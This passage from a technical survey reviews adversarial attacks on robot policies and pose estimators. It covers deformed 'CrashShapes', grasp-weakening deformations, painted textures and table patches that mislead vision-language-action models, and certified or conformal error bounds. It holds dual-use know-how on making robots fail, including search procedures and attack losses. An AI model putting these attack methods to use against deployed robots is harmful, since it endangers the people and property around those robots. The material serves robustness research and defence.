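After each deformation, the program aligns the new mesh with the original by finding the rigid motion that best matches their anchor points. The deformed object therefore still has a meaningful pose, defined by the parts that did not change.

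### The search for CrashShapes

Let π be the policy, M the original mesh and D_θ(M) the mesh after moving the handles by θ. The search looks for

θ* = argmin_θ J(π, D_θ(M)), with D_θ(M) ∈ G(M)

J now stands for the policy's measured performance, and G(M) is the set of physically plausible deformations. The search has four steps:

1. Create ten sets of small random handle movements.
2. Add random noise to half of the handles in each set.
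3. Deform the mesh accordingly and run the policy on each new shape in a simulator.
4. Keep the shapes with the worst performance, copy them to refill the population and return to step 2.

After ten rounds, the program returns the worst shape it has found. Goel and colleagues call a shape that causes a severe failure a CrashShape. This black-box attack changes half of the handles at a time, so it can adjust one part of a promising shape without undoing the rest. A search takes half an hour to four hours on one graphics card.

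The researchers also ran searches with a limit τ on the average distance that the n handles move:

(1/n) Σ ‖dᵢ‖ ≤ τ

If a candidate exceeds the limit, the program shrinks all its movements by the same factor. The limit applies to the average movement, so it still allows large local changes. With ten handles and a limit of 1 mm, one handle could move 10 mm if the others stayed still.

### Results in simulation

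The grasping test used Contact-GraspNet, a neural network that proposes grasps from a point cloud without a stored model or an object pose. The researchers chose 22 household objects that it could already grasp at least 25% of the time. They made 64 attempts with each shape. To succeed, the gripper had to keep hold of the object while lifting it and shaking it sideways by 10 cm.

The success rate fell by an average of 76.3% in relative terms, which would take a success rate of 80% down to about 19%. The table also gives the relative drops for inserting a plug and for opening a drawer, where performance is how far the drawer opened.

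| Task | Handles chosen by model | Handles chosen by person | With movement limit |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Grasping | 76.3 | 63.4 | 58.3 |
| Drawer opening, state-based policy | 61.9 | 98.9 | 44.7 |
| Plug insertion, state-based policy | 67.4 | 74.0 | 60.9 |
| Plug insertion, point-cloud policy | 77.7 | 71.7 | 43.4 |

The limited searches used the model's handles for grasping and a person's for the other tasks.

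Random deformations cause much of the damage that the full search method does. For grasping, random deformations of the model's chosen handles produced a drop of 65.1%, compared with 76.3% for the full method. With randomly chosen handles, the corresponding drops were 63.3% and 68.4%.

The drops are probably somewhat exaggerated, because each one uses the lowest success rate measured during the search. If a policy's true success rate were 25% for all 100 shapes tried, with 64 attempts per shape, the lowest measured rate would typically be about 12%. That would count as a drop of about half, even though no deformation had any effect. For an object with a true rate of 90%, chance would produce a drop of only about a tenth. Retesting the selected shapes with new attempts would remove this bias.

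### Printed shapes on real robots

Tests on physical robots provide that fresh evidence. Goel and colleagues printed two CrashShapes of a USB plug and made 40 insertion attempts with each. The success rate was 90% for the original plug, 22.5% for one CrashShape and 55% for the other. The simulated success rates for the two CrashShapes were 25% and 45%, within 10 percentage points of the physical results.

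They also printed one CrashShape each for a mustard bottle and a screwdriver and made 20 grasp attempts per shape, using Contact-GraspNet and a single depth camera. Success fell from 80% to 30% for the bottle and from 90% to 35% for the screwdriver. These rates are uncertain because there were so few attempts. For the screwdriver, the 95% confidence interval is about 70% to 97% for the original shape and about 18% to 57% for the CrashShape, so the drop is very unlikely to be chance. Only two of the 22 objects were printed, so the results do not give an average for the whole set.

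### A policy that never receives the shape

The plug insertion failures are the most relevant to systems built on a fixed model and a pose. A state-based policy controlled the robot and received 24 numbers at each step:

- seven joint positions of the arm
- seven numbers for the gripper's position and rotation
- seven numbers for the target's position and rotation
- three numbers for the displacement from the gripper to the target

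None of these numbers describes the plug's shape. The policy also does not receive the plug's pose, so it has to rely on the plug sitting in the gripper as it did during training.

A new shape can break that assumption while all 24 numbers remain correct. Suppose the plug's deformed body makes it sit 3 degrees askew between the fingers. If the connector's tip is 30 mm from the fingers, it moves sideways by

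30 · sin 3° ≈ 1.6 mm

The gripper can then reach exactly the right place and still press the connector against the edge of the socket. The policy was trained with errors in the target position of up to 1 mm along each horizontal axis, but always with the same plug.

Goel and colleagues show one failure in which the plug turned in the gripper as it touched the socket, so its pose no longer matched what the policy assumed, even if it had at the start. Continuously estimating the plug's pose from camera images might have revealed the turn. This would not help if the plug stayed in place but its new shape changed how it slid against the socket.

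A policy that observes the object's shape can still be vulnerable. The point-cloud policy receives 500 points from depth cameras, yet its success rate fell by as much as 77.7%. It was also trained on the original plug, so its training did little to teach it how to respond to other shapes. With the movement limit, its success rate fell less than the state-based policy's, by 43.4% compared with 60.9%.

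### Retraining on the shapes that caused failure

Goel and colleagues used reinforcement learning in simulation to retrain the state-based policy separately on each printed CrashShape, together with the original plug. They then ran the new policies on the real robot without further training. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Retrained on | Tested on | Simulation, before | Simulation, after | Robot, before | Robot, after |
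|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| CrashShape 1 | CrashShape 1 | 25.0 | 87.8 | 22.5 | 90.0 |
| CrashShape 1 | original plug | 96.0 | 87.5 | 90.0 | 85.0 |
| CrashShape 2 | CrashShape 2 | 45.0 | 93.8 | 55.0 | 82.5 |
| CrashShape 2 | original plug | 96.0 | 96.0 | 90.0 | 95.0 |

The recovery rules out the explanation that the deformed plugs could not fit the socket, and it shows that a policy without shape information can handle more than one shape. The policy might have learned a motion that suits both plugs. It might also infer which plug it is holding from how the gripper moves after contact, since its network has a memory of earlier steps. The experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

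The researchers conclude that retraining preserved performance on the original plug. But in the simulation results for CrashShape 1, success on the original fell from 96% to 87.5%, which suggests that retraining reduced performance. If each rate comes from the usual 128 simulated trials, the drop is larger than chance would normally produce. The drop from 90% to 85% on the real robot means little by itself, because it is a difference of two attempts out of 40.

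Goel and colleagues did not report whether a policy retrained on one CrashShape still fails on the other. They also did not report a new search against the retrained policies, which would show whether retraining had made them more generally robust or had only fixed the known failures. Training the point-cloud policy on five CrashShapes together raised its success from 31.3% to 81.3%, but this too was measured on the shapes it had trained on.

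An earlier paper on suction grippers, *Dex-Net 3.0* (2017), found that a network trained only on a set of difficult objects grasped them much better than one trained on a larger collection that included them. It concluded that such training can work if the training objects closely match those the robot will meet. That condition is a reason for caution, because an attacker can choose a shape that does not match the training objects.

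### Three causes that the results do not separate

The drop in success does not explain why a shape makes a policy fail, and Goel and colleagues name automatic diagnosis as future work. Suppose a deformed bottle has a narrower waist. Contact-GraspNet might estimate the surface incorrectly and close the gripper in the wrong place, which would be a perception error. It might select a sensible place where the curved plastic gives the fingers too little contact. Or it might rank a bad grasp above many good ones that are still available.

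Researchers could help separate these causes by sampling thousands of grasps on the deformed bottle and testing each one in a simulator. If almost none held, the shape would be hard to grasp, and a better planner would help little. If many held but the network's choice did not, the failure would come from the network. Running the network on a perfect point cloud of the whole surface would then show how much of the problem came from incomplete depth data.

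A further test for a robot that uses a stored model would be to execute the recorded grasp on the deformed object at its true pose. A failure in this test would not be caused by pose estimation. Burde and colleagues' success rates do not include such failures.

### AdvGrasp and the physics of a planned grasp

*AdvGrasp* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2025) comes close to that test. It takes an object and a grasp that works, then deforms the object so that the same grasp fails. The robot does not replan after the change, and neither would a system that looks up its grasp from a stored model.

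The program tries to weaken the grasp in two respects. Lift capability, LC, is the weight that the grasp can hold per unit of gripping force. Stability, GS, measures the smallest disturbance that the grasp cannot resist. Its calculation uses wrenches, which combine a force and a torque into six numbers. The wrenches that the fingers can apply form a region around zero, and GS is the distance from zero to the region's nearest boundary. The full objective for a deformed object O′ is

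minimise over O′: LC(O′) + λ₁ · GS(O′) + λ₂ · Lap(O′)

The last term penalises rough surfaces, with λ₁ = 10,000 and λ₂ = 50. To change the shape, the program places a grid of control points on a box around the object and moves them, which bends the mesh inside. It tries random movements and sometimes accepts one that weakens the attack, to avoid settling on a shape too early. It then repeats the process with finer grids.

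One way to reduce lift capability is to move the centre of mass away from the grasp axis, the line between the two fingers. If a 0.5 kg object's centre of mass moves 20 mm sideways from a horizontal grasp axis, gravity adds a torque of

0.5 · 9.81 · 0.020 ≈ 0.1 N·m

The fingers can resist this twist only through friction. If each soft fingertip presses evenly on a circular patch of radius r with force F, the most torque it can resist is (2/3)μrF. With μ = 0.6 and r = 5 mm, two fingers together resist 0.004 N·m per newton of force, so they must each press with about 25 N to stop the object from turning. Holding its weight without the added torque takes only

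0.5 · 9.81 / (2 · 0.6) ≈ 4 N

A robot set to grip with 10 N would lift the original object but let the changed one rotate, even with a perfect pose estimate.

### How much AdvGrasp weakened the grasps

The AdvGrasp-20 benchmark contains 20 objects, each with ten grasps for a two-finger gripper and five for a three-finger gripper. Three existing planners produced the grasps, and the researchers kept only those that lifted the original object in simulation. They counted a grasp as failed if the object slipped by more than 2 cm or turned by more than 10 degrees.

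The table shows averages over the 20 objects. The gripping force is the minimum needed to lift 1 kg, and the disturbance is the largest outside force that a grasp could withstand in all 50 directions tested.

| Measure | Two fingers, original | Two fingers, deformed | Three fingers, original | Three fingers, deformed |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Gripping force needed (N) | 19.8 | 26.1 | 11.8 | 19.9 |
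| Maximum mass lifted (kg) | 3.6 | 3.1 | 5.8 | 3.1 |
| Disturbance withstood (N) | 32.8 | 21.6 | 43.0 | 27.4 |

The effect varied greatly between objects. The force needed to lift the strawberry with two fingers rose from 8.3 to 33.2 N, and the disturbance that the computer mouse could withstand fell from 25 to 1 N. But six of the 20 objects became easier to lift with two fingers. The toy airplane needed 14.6 N after the attack, half the original 29.2 N. The program optimises calculated scores, which do not always predict what happens in the simulator.

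An attack on lift capability alone raised the average two-finger force to 27.3 N, slightly more than the attack that combined both goals did.

For the physical test, the researchers printed two objects in their original and deformed shapes and added lead balls to bring each to 1 kg. The robot lifted the original soup can but dropped the deformed one when gripping with 20 N, and did the same with a bottle at 30 N. Both forces were between the averages needed in simulation for the original and deformed shapes, which were 16.2 and 32.0 N for the can and 27.9 and 32.8 N for the bottle. A firmer grip might therefore have held both deformed objects, but it could crush objects more fragile than the printed models.

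PointNetGPD, a network that classifies grasps as good or bad, did not reliably identify the weakened grasps. Its input covers only the surface near the fingers, so it cannot detect that the centre of mass has moved.

### Changes that leave the surface intact

A simpler attack would be to hide a weight, like the lead balls in the AdvGrasp test, at one end of a hollow object. This would move the centre of mass without changing the surface, so the stored mesh would still match, every camera view would look normal, and the estimated pose would be correct. The lead balls also complicate the AdvGrasp test, because the object's balance depends on their position as well as on its outer shape.

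Extra weight can make a policy fail more often, even without a deliberate search. *PiHand* (2026) made objects four times heavier in a simulated tabletop task. The success rate of its policy fell by 11.7% in relative terms, while the rates for two comparison methods fell by 52.8% and 67.2%. Each policy was trained only once, so some of the difference may be due to chance.

Common robustness tests can miss such failures. In *LIBERO-Plus*, Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025) test policies that follow written instructions under seven varied conditions, including lighting, camera position and object layout, but do not vary the objects' shape or mass. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) lists object geometry among the factors to which such policies remain highly sensitive. *ROBOGATE* (2026) covers more physical properties, searching over friction, mass, centre-of-mass offset,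 size and basic shape. It also records whether the gripper missed the object, lost its grip, hit something or ran out of time. If the gripper lost its grip when the pose was known to be correct, an engineer would check weight, friction or shape before the camera.

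## Painted objects that mislead policies without an explicit pose

An end-to-end policy is a neural network that takes camera images and directly outputs the robot's next movement, such as a small shift and turn of the gripper. It uses no stored object model and computes no pose, so it avoids failures caused by a mesh of the wrong size or an attack on PnP or ICP. In 2026, several groups still made such policies fail, in simulation and on real robots, by painting objects or laying printed patches on the table.

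### A bottle that attracts the gripper

*Beyond the Patch* (Lee, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a white-box attack on a policy that uses images from a camera on a robot's wrist to move the gripper to a can of tomato soup. The attack optimised the surface colours of a second object, a mustard bottle, without changing its shape, to make the gripper go to the bottle instead.

Suppose the policy's output would move the gripper to position p, pointing in direction v. If the bottle is at b, the main part of the loss is

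L_pose = 1 − cos ∠(v, b − p) + 0.1 · ‖b − p‖

This value is small when the gripper is close to the bottle and points at it. As the gripper approaches, the bottle stays in the wrist camera's view, so the texture can also affect the next image. When Lee and colleagues instead optimised the texture to change the policy's output in any direction, the gripper missed the can in 15.2% of simulated episodes, compared with 81.8% for the full method. The bottle tended to leave the camera's view, after which the policy recovered.

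A smaller term in the loss shifts the policy's attention from the can to the bottle. It uses an attention map like the one in U6DA, but with the size of the robot's movement instead of the segmentation score. This term helped only a little, since the gripper still missed the can in 79.4% of episodes without it.

Because the robot simulator provides no gradients for surface colours, Lee and colleagues drew the bottle with a separate differentiable renderer and pasted the result into the simulator's image. The attacker therefore needs the bottle's mesh and its pose relative to the camera, even though the policy uses neither.

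The texture has to mislead the policy both from across the table and from close up. With a focal length of 600 pixels, a stripe 1 mm wide covers 2.4 pixels at 25 cm but only 0.75 pixels at 80 cm, so fine detail has little effect from far away. The optimisation therefore started with mostly distant views, which produced a coarse pattern, and moved in five stages to near views, which added detail. In the reverse order, the gripper missed the can in 69.4% of episodes, because the later stages blurred the fine detail. With all distances mixed throughout, it missed in 75.4%. At each step, the researchers applied expectation over transformation to views collected from short runs of the policy.

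### Solid objects and flat patches

For comparison, Lee and colleagues optimised the top face of a thin slab in the same way. The table shows the percentages of episodes in which the gripper went to the adversarial object and in which it missed the can. At 0 degrees, the camera started directly above the object. All episodes began in positions from which the original policy could reach the can.

| Viewing angle | Drawn to bottle | Drawn to flat patch | Can missed, bottle | Can missed, flat patch |
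|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 0–10° | 78.0 | 73.0 | 79.0 | 77.0 |
| 30–40° | 64.0 | 46.4 | 74.0 | 65.0 |
| 60–70° | 40.0 | 15.0 | 55.0 | 48.8 |
| 70–90° | 34.2 | 10.6 | 56.6 | 44.2 |
| Average of all eight ranges | 57.9 | 39.9 | 69.2 | 60.6 |

The flat patch is less effective from the side because it appears narrower. At 80 degrees from vertical, its visible area is cos 80°, or about 17%, of its visible area from above at the same distance. A bottle always has a painted side facing the camera. The two attacks were almost equally effective when the camera looked straight down, so an attacker has little reason to paint a solid object if the robot uses a fixed overhead camera.

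The texture made the source policy, built on ResNet18, miss the can in 81.1% of episodes. It also worked on policies built on other image networks, causing misses in 78.3% of episodes with the closely related ResNet34 and about 70% with VGG16 and Inception-v3.

In the real tests, the researchers mounted a camera on the wrist of a Fetch robot and made a painted cube and a painted cylinder. They ran 30 trials with each object in each of two scenes, where the robot had to reach a soup can or a plain cube. The robot missed its target in 60% to 77% of trials and went to the painted object in 50% to 73%. Hiding 40–70% of the painted object reduced the share of missed targets to 50% and 57% in the two scenes. With so few trials, the differences between scenes and shapes could easily be due to chance.

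The robot only had to bring its gripper within 10 cm of the target. Grasping needs far more precision, so a texture too weak to pull the gripper 10 cm off course might still ruin a grasp. These experiments do not measure such small errors.

### Policies that follow instructions

Most recent attacks target vision-language-action models, large end-to-end policies that take a written instruction along with the camera images and can each perform many tasks. The usual test is LIBERO, a simulated benchmark whose four suites vary the objects' positions (Spatial), the objects themselves (Object), the goal (Goal) and the length of the task (Long).

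Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Tex3D*, painted the objects that such models were supposed to handle. They also pasted a differentiable rendering of the object into the simulator's image, but gave more weight to moments when the scene changes quickly. If fₜ is a feature vector computed from the image at time t, the rate of change is

vₜ = ½ ‖fₜ₊₁ − fₜ₋₁‖

The weight of each moment depends on this rate and how it changes. In one example, the moment of grasping had a weight of 0.90 and the start of the task 0.20. On OpenVLA, a widely used open model, the weighted attack raised the average failure rate from 24.1% to 88.1%, compared with 82.1% when all moments counted equally. Random noise on the object raised it only to 31.1%, so an unfamiliar surface alone does not explain the failures.

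The attack also worked on a real Franka arm with one colour camera. Chen and colleagues ran 100 trials per task with 3D-printed objects. The painted objects caused failure rates of 66.8% to 67.6%, compared with 40.8% to 50.8% for a flat patch. Optimising the patch over many viewing conditions raised its failure rates to between 49.8% and 56.6%.

These attacks use the model's gradients, but Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Vulnerabilities*, needed only its outputs. They painted a ball with a radius of 3 cm and placed it in the robot's workspace. To improve the pattern P, they added a random change cΔ, in which every entry of Δ is +1 or −1, ran the robot, then subtracted the same change and ran it again:

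∇L ≈ Δ · ( L(P + cΔ) − L(P − cΔ) ) / 2c

Two runs give a rough gradient for all 49,152 colour values of the pattern, but the optimisation still took about a week on a powerful graphics card. On a real two-armed robot, the average success rate over five tasks fell from 60.2% to 28.4% for the model Pi0 and from 43.2% to 17.6% for the model RDT. However, the comparison was with a workspace that had no ball, so an ordinary ball might also have caused some failures.

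As with the backdoors in *6DAttack*, making a policy fail is easier than making it fail in a chosen way. *UniTexture* (Dai, Dai et al., 2026) optimised one texture for all ten tasks of a LIBERO suite, aiming to make the gripper move upwards. Average success in simulation fell from 90.0% to 48.4%. With a painted bowl, the model π₀.₅ shifted its movements upwards, as intended. OpenVLA's success in the Spatial suite fell further, to 25%, but its movements shifted slightly downwards on average.

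### Moving a patch to choose which object the robot drops

*One Patch, Many Policies* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, November 2026) presented a patch that an attacker can redirect without recomputing it. The patch is a 25 cm square that lies on the table beneath an object and leaves the object itself unchanged.

They computed the patch on FastWAM, a world action model, which is a type of policy that learns to predict how a scene will change as well as how to act. Just before FastWAM outputs its movements, it holds them as a set of 32 internal vectors. If h is this set for the clean image and h′ the set for the image with the patch, the attack maximises

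1 − cos ∠(h, h′)

This objective does not specify a particular wrong movement, so one patch can be used for tasks that require different movements. Liu and colleagues optimised the patch on the Long suite only, then tested it on all four suites. They also tested it on two other world action models, LaWAM and Cosmos Policy, and on two vision-language-action models, OpenVLA-OFT and π₀ (which Yang and colleagues call Pi0), without using any information from those four policies.

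The table gives success rates in percent, each from 400 simulated episodes. A second version of the patch, which used a different distance measure, gave similar results.

| Policy | No patch | Random patch under object | Optimised patch under object | Optimised patch at table centre |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| FastWAM | 95.50 | 62.25 | 32.50 | 78.25 |
| LaWAM | 99.00 | 92.25 | 36.75 | 81.25 |
| Cosmos Policy | 98.50 | 86.00 | 38.75 | 74.75 |
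| OpenVLA-OFT | 96.25 | 87.50 | 50.00 | 78.00 |
| π₀ | 93.00 | 76.25 | 26.00 | 50.50 |

The pattern's position strongly affects how much harm it does. For FastWAM, a random pattern under the object did more harm than the optimised one in the middle of the table. For the other four policies, the optimised pattern did more harm even at the centre, so its design also contributes. The damage varied by task too. Success fell to between 7% and 36% in the Long and Object suites, but remained between 33% and 80% in Spatial and Goal.

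To redirect the attack, Liu and colleagues placed the patch under the second object instead of the first in six tasks that involve moving two objects. The robot completed the task in only 7 of 300 episodes. In 265 of the 293 failures, it had finished with the first object, which suggests that the attacker can choose where the task fails. A matching count for patches under the first object would strengthen this evidence, because robots may tend to fail late in a long task anyway. All six tasks also came from the suite used to compute the patch. Liu and colleagues also report that printed patches disrupted a real robot.

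Patches vary widely in how well they work on policies they were not computed on. In *When Robots Obey the Patch*, Lu, Yu and colleagues (2025) computed a flat patch on OpenVLA and placed it where it covered no objects. It cut the success rate of a closely related model from 98.25% to 5.75%, but π₀'s only from 92% to 86%. When Liu and colleagues recomputed this type of patch on FastWAM and put it under the object, π₀'s success rate fell to 49%. Both the surrogate model and the placement changed, so we cannot tell from this comparison which mattered more.

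Resistance to one patch is also weak evidence of resistance to others. Wu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *PASA-KV*, reduced FastWAM's success from 92.4% to zero with a white-box patch. A real Piper arm running FastWAM failed all ten attempts at each of three tasks. The same method left Cosmos Policy's success at 89.2%, but Liu and colleagues' patch reduced it to 38.75% without any access to the model.

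### With and without an explicit pose

A robot can check a pose estimate against the image by rendering the object at that pose. If it mistook the mustard bottle for the soup can, the shape and label of the rendered can would not match the image. The robot cannot check a movement, such as 10 mm left and 5 mm down, in this way. Several movements may be reasonable for the same image, because the robot can approach a can from different sides.

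Chen and colleagues suggest filtering out implausible or harmful actions. Such a filter might catch part of Yang and colleagues' attack, whose loss rewards sudden changes in the gripper's direction. It would do little against the painted bottle, because the gripper makes an ordinary reaching movement towards the wrong object. To recognise that error, a monitor would need to estimate at least the position of the right object.

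An end-to-end policy has the advantage of not using a stored object model, which could be the wrong size, but it may have learned a similar link between size and distance from its training objects. If so, this assumption would be spread across the network's parameters, where an engineer could not simply measure and correct it. The point-cloud policy that failed on CrashShapes also had no explicit object pose among its inputs.

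The two designs also differ in how much of the scene can influence the result. A painted bottle outside a pose estimator's crop can mislead only the detector that chooses the crop. An end-to-end policy processes the whole image at every step, so an attacker has repeated chances to influence it. But new images also let the policy correct a mistake, as Lee and colleagues' policy did when the bottle left the camera's view. A pose-based robot can also correct mistakes if it keeps estimating the pose as it moves.

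Self-driving systems can also be modular or end-to-end. According to *AD²* (2026), modular systems produce intermediate outputs between perception, prediction and planning, but errors pass from one stage to the next. End-to-end systems are differentiable from sensor data to control signals. Most attack studies on self-driving cars have targeted modular systems.

No published study appears to compare a pose-based robot with an end-to-end one under the same attack. The existing results don't show which is more robust, because U6DA reports wrong poses after changes to an image file, while Lee and colleagues report missed targets after changes to a physical object. A fair test would have both robots reach for the same can from the same starting positions, with a painted bottle nearby, and would use a separate texture optimised against each robot. A texture optimised only against the end-to-end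 policy would be a white-box attack on that policy but a transfer attack on the pose estimator, which would make the pose-based robot look safer than it is.

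## Checking and certifying a pose estimate

Certification aims to prove that the pose error stays within a chosen bound for every image in a limited set. Such a proof must also cover the neural network that produces the measurements, whereas Carlone's guarantees cover only the geometric fitting.

In *Certifying Robustness of Learning-Based Keypoint Detection and Pose Estimation Methods* (August 2024), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Boeing applied this idea to a basic keypoint pipeline without RANSAC. They tested it only on a parked airplane seen from above, with 23 keypoints.

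### Which image changes the certificate covers

The user supplies a clean image X₀ and several changed versions X₁, …, Xₙ. The certificate then covers every blend of them:

X = Σᵢ wᵢXᵢ, with every wᵢ ≥ 0 and Σᵢ wᵢ = 1

If X₁ and X₂ are the clean image made brighter and darker by 2 on a scale of 0 to 255, the blends include every uniform brightness change from −2 to 2. Blends represent changes in an object's position less well. If X₁ has a truck on the left of the airplane and X₂ has one on the right, their blends show two partly transparent trucks, not a solid truck somewhere in between. The set also leaves out any movement of the airplane or the camera.

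The certified set contains only blends of a clean image and four changed versions of it, so it is much smaller than the set of images an attacker with a perturbation budget can reach. These blends can vary in only four independent ways. The smaller of the study's two networks takes images of 64 by 64 pixels, which have 12,288 colour values, and a gradient-sign attack can change each value separately. Even an attack with ε = 1 would therefore usually fall outside the certified set.

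### From a pose limit to keypoint limits

The user states how large a pose error is acceptable, but the network outputs keypoints. To connect the two, the method uses the derivative of the PnP solution, as Theau and Ducoffe did for their runway attack. For small errors,

δξ ≈ M δv

where δv lists the 46 coordinate errors of the 23 keypoints, δξ lists the six pose errors, and the matrix M depends on the object's pose. If coordinate j can be wrong by at most dⱼ in either direction, the worst error in pose number i is Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| dⱼ. This must not exceed the user's limit bᵢ:

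κ · Σⱼ |Mᵢⱼ| dⱼ ≤ bᵢ, for all six pose numbers

The safety factor κ leaves a margin for error in the approximation. An optimiser makes the keypoint limits dⱼ as large as possible within these constraints, so a keypoint with little influence on the pose gets a larger limit.

The last step is to prove that the network stays within the limits. For each keypoint, the network outputs a heatmap, a grid of scores whose peak marks the predicted position. The method divides the heatmap into blocks of 2d + 1 pixels per side, with the true keypoint at the centre of one block, and averages the scores in each. A verification program must then prove that the block containing the true keypoint has the highest average for every image in the set. Existing software can do this because it is the same task as proving that a classifier never changes its label, with blocks in place of labels. If the program cannot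 decide for the whole set, it splits the problem in two and tries again.

### How many cases the method certified

The researchers started from 200 photographs and pasted in people and vehicles of the kind found at airports, or changed the brightness or contrast. The table gives the percentage of cases certified and the average time in seconds for the smaller network, with κ = 1. The looser limit allows errors of up to 15 degrees about each axis and 6, 6 and 30 m in position. The stricter one allows up to 10 degrees and 4, 4 and 20 m. The table excludes cases in which the error on the clean image already exceeded the limit.

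| Changed images in the set | Certified, stricter limit | Time | Certified, looser limit | Time |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Two with an object beside the airplane | 55.0 | 38 | 88.5 | 12 |
| Four with an object beside the airplane | 55.3 | 73 | 85.5 | 23 |
| Two with an object overlapping the airplane | 42.2 | 82 | 74.1 | 31 |
| Four with an object overlapping the airplane | 28.0 | 109 | 50.4 | 60 |
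| Brightness changed by up to 2 | 56.0 | 223 | 88.5 | 65 |
| Contrast changed by up to 1% | 56.0 | 176 | 87.4 | 49 |

Even the stricter limit is loose. The stored model is a Boeing 777-300ER, about 74 m long, so a position error of 20 m would fail the usual ADD test by a wide margin. One likely reason for such loose limits is the small input, in which each pixel covers about 30 by 19 pixels of the original photograph.

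ResNet-18, a larger network with about 12 million parameters, takes images of 256 by 256 pixels. The changes tested on it were four squares of 3 by 3 random pixels. At the looser limit, the method certified 93.5% of cases with the squares away from the airplane and 94.0% with the squares on keypoints. The keypoint cases took 26 minutes each on average. These certificates cover only the four chosen squares and their blends, so they don't rule out attacks that use other squares.

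The certificates are also not strict proofs about the pose, because M is only an approximation. The researchers tested 15 million random combinations with all keypoints moved to the edges of their permitted ranges, and about 0.1% of the resulting poses exceeded the stricter limit. Raising κ to 1.5 nearly eliminated these cases but reduced the certified share for objects beside the airplane to about 17%. The method also relies on each heatmap having a single symmetric peak, which was roughly true of the images they measured.

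### Why separate keypoint limits are too strict

Suppose two keypoints lie on a horizontal line, 100 pixels apart, and have vertical errors v₁ and v₂. The line tilts by about (v₂ − v₁)/100 radians, and its centre moves by (v₁ + v₂)/2 pixels. If the robot can tolerate a tilt of 0.04 radians and a shift of 10 pixels, the errors are acceptable when

|v₂ − v₁| ≤ 4 and |v₁ + v₂| ≤ 20

If the two keypoints have separate but equal limits, those limits must allow for the worst case, in which one keypoint moves up and the other moves down. Each keypoint may therefore move by only 2 pixels. If both move up by 5 pixels, the line does not tilt and its centre shifts by only 5 pixels. This pose is acceptable, but it is not certified because both keypoints exceed their limits.

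With 23 keypoints, setting a separate limit for each one excludes nearly all acceptable pose errors. When the 2024 researchers sampled acceptable errors at random, only about 3 in 100,000 kept every keypoint within its limit.

Luo and Liu, who had both worked on the earlier method, removed this restriction in *From Decoupled to Coupled* (March 2026). They illustrate the problem with a 3 by 3 pixel image containing two keypoints, one at the centre and one in the top-left corner. There are 81 possible combinations of errors that keep both keypoints within the image. The joint rule, which requires the four coordinate errors to sum to between −1 and 1, permits 30 of them. The separate limits permit only three, in which the central keypoint moves sideways by at most one pixel and the other stays still.

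Their method first computes a set that contains every heatmap the network could produce from the allowed images:

Z = C + Σₖ aₖGₖ, with every aₖ between −1 and 1

C is a central set of heatmaps, and each Gₖ is a direction in which they can vary. A mixed-integer linear program, an optimisation problem in which some variables must be whole numbers, searches Z for heatmaps whose peaks form a forbidden combination. If it finds none, the network is certified. If it finds any, the result is inconclusive, because Z also contains heatmaps that the network cannot produce.

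Considering every pixel as a possible peak would make the search slow, so the program drops pixels whose highest possible score is below the lowest possible score of a permitted pixel. For objects beside the airplane, this cuts the number of yes-or-no variables from about 94,000 to about 50.

Luo and Liu used the same airplane images and the smaller network. The table gives percentages for sets with one changed image, in which an object stands beside the airplane. For the last column, the researchers tried 100 random blends per case and counted the cases in which all 100 passed.

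| Rotation limit | Position limits (m) | Certified jointly | Certified separately | Passed random tests |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| 10° | 4, 4, 20 | 99.5 | 47.5 | 100.0 |
| 5° | 2, 2, 10 | 99.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 2° | 0.8, 0.8, 4 | 71.6 | 0.0 | 100.0 |
| 1° | 0.4, 0.4, 2 | 10.3 | 0.0 | 88.7 |

The true share of robust cases lies between the share certified jointly and the share that passed the random tests, since 100 random blends can miss a failure. At the 1-degree limit this range is wide, from 10.3% to 88.7%. The network itself also fell short at this limit, with keypoints accurate enough in only 97 of the 200 clean images.

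Objects on top of the airplane were harder to certify. With four such images in the set and the 10-degree limit, joint verification certified 51.6% of cases and separate verification 31.0%. The joint method was slower here, taking 231 seconds compared with 66 for separate verification. For one object beside the airplane, the joint method took about 12 seconds.

Luo and Liu prove that a certified network keeps its keypoint errors within the joint limits for every image in the set. These limits come from the linear approximation of PnP, so the proof is strict only for the keypoints, and the claim about the pose is approximate.

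### What stays outside the certificate

Both methods assume the stored model is accurate. They compare the pose from the altered image with the pose that PnP computes from the correct keypoints, using the same 3D points for both. If an object were built 5% too large, its distance would still be estimated as 762 mm instead of 800 mm, and a certificate would guarantee only that image changes cannot move the estimate far from that wrong distance. If the object is bent, there may be no correct pose to certify.

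The verifier also needs the true keypoint positions in the clean image, so it can certify labelled images before the robot starts work but not new images whose pose is still unknown. Each certificate covers only one image and does not guarantee the estimate for another, even one of the same airplane.

### Error bounds for a new image

Conformal prediction offers a different kind of guarantee, which a robot can compute for each new image. It measures an estimator's errors on labelled calibration images and uses them to predict how large the next error could be. Yang and Pavone (2023), in *Object Pose Estimation with Statistical Guarantees*, applied it to keypoints. They gave each calibration image a score based on its worst keypoint:

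s = maxₖ pₖ · ‖yₖ − qₖ‖

Here qₖ is the predicted position of keypoint k, yₖ is its true position, and pₖ is the height of the heatmap's peak, used as a measure of confidence. With 200 calibration images and a target of 90%, the method sets c to the 20th largest score. In a new image, it draws a circle of radius c/pₖ around each predicted keypoint. If c = 4 pixels and pₖ = 0.5, the radius is 8 pixels.

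The reasoning behind the 90% is simple. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, its score is equally likely to take any of the 201 places in the ranking. The chance that it exceeds the 20th largest calibration score is 20/201, just under 10%. Otherwise, all the true keypoints lie inside their circles. The true pose must then belong to the set of poses that project every model point Xₖ into its circle:

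{ (R, t) : ‖π(RXₖ + t) − qₖ‖ ≤ c/pₖ for all k }

Yang and Pavone average sample poses from this set and compute an upper bound on how far the true pose can be from the average. On LINEMOD Occlusion, the sets contained the true pose in about 90% of images when the target was 90%, and in about 60% when it was 60%. The 1,214 test images included the 200 used for calibration, which may have improved these results slightly. Some of the bounds were useless because they allowed a rotation error of up to 180 degrees. Computing a bound took about 8 seconds.

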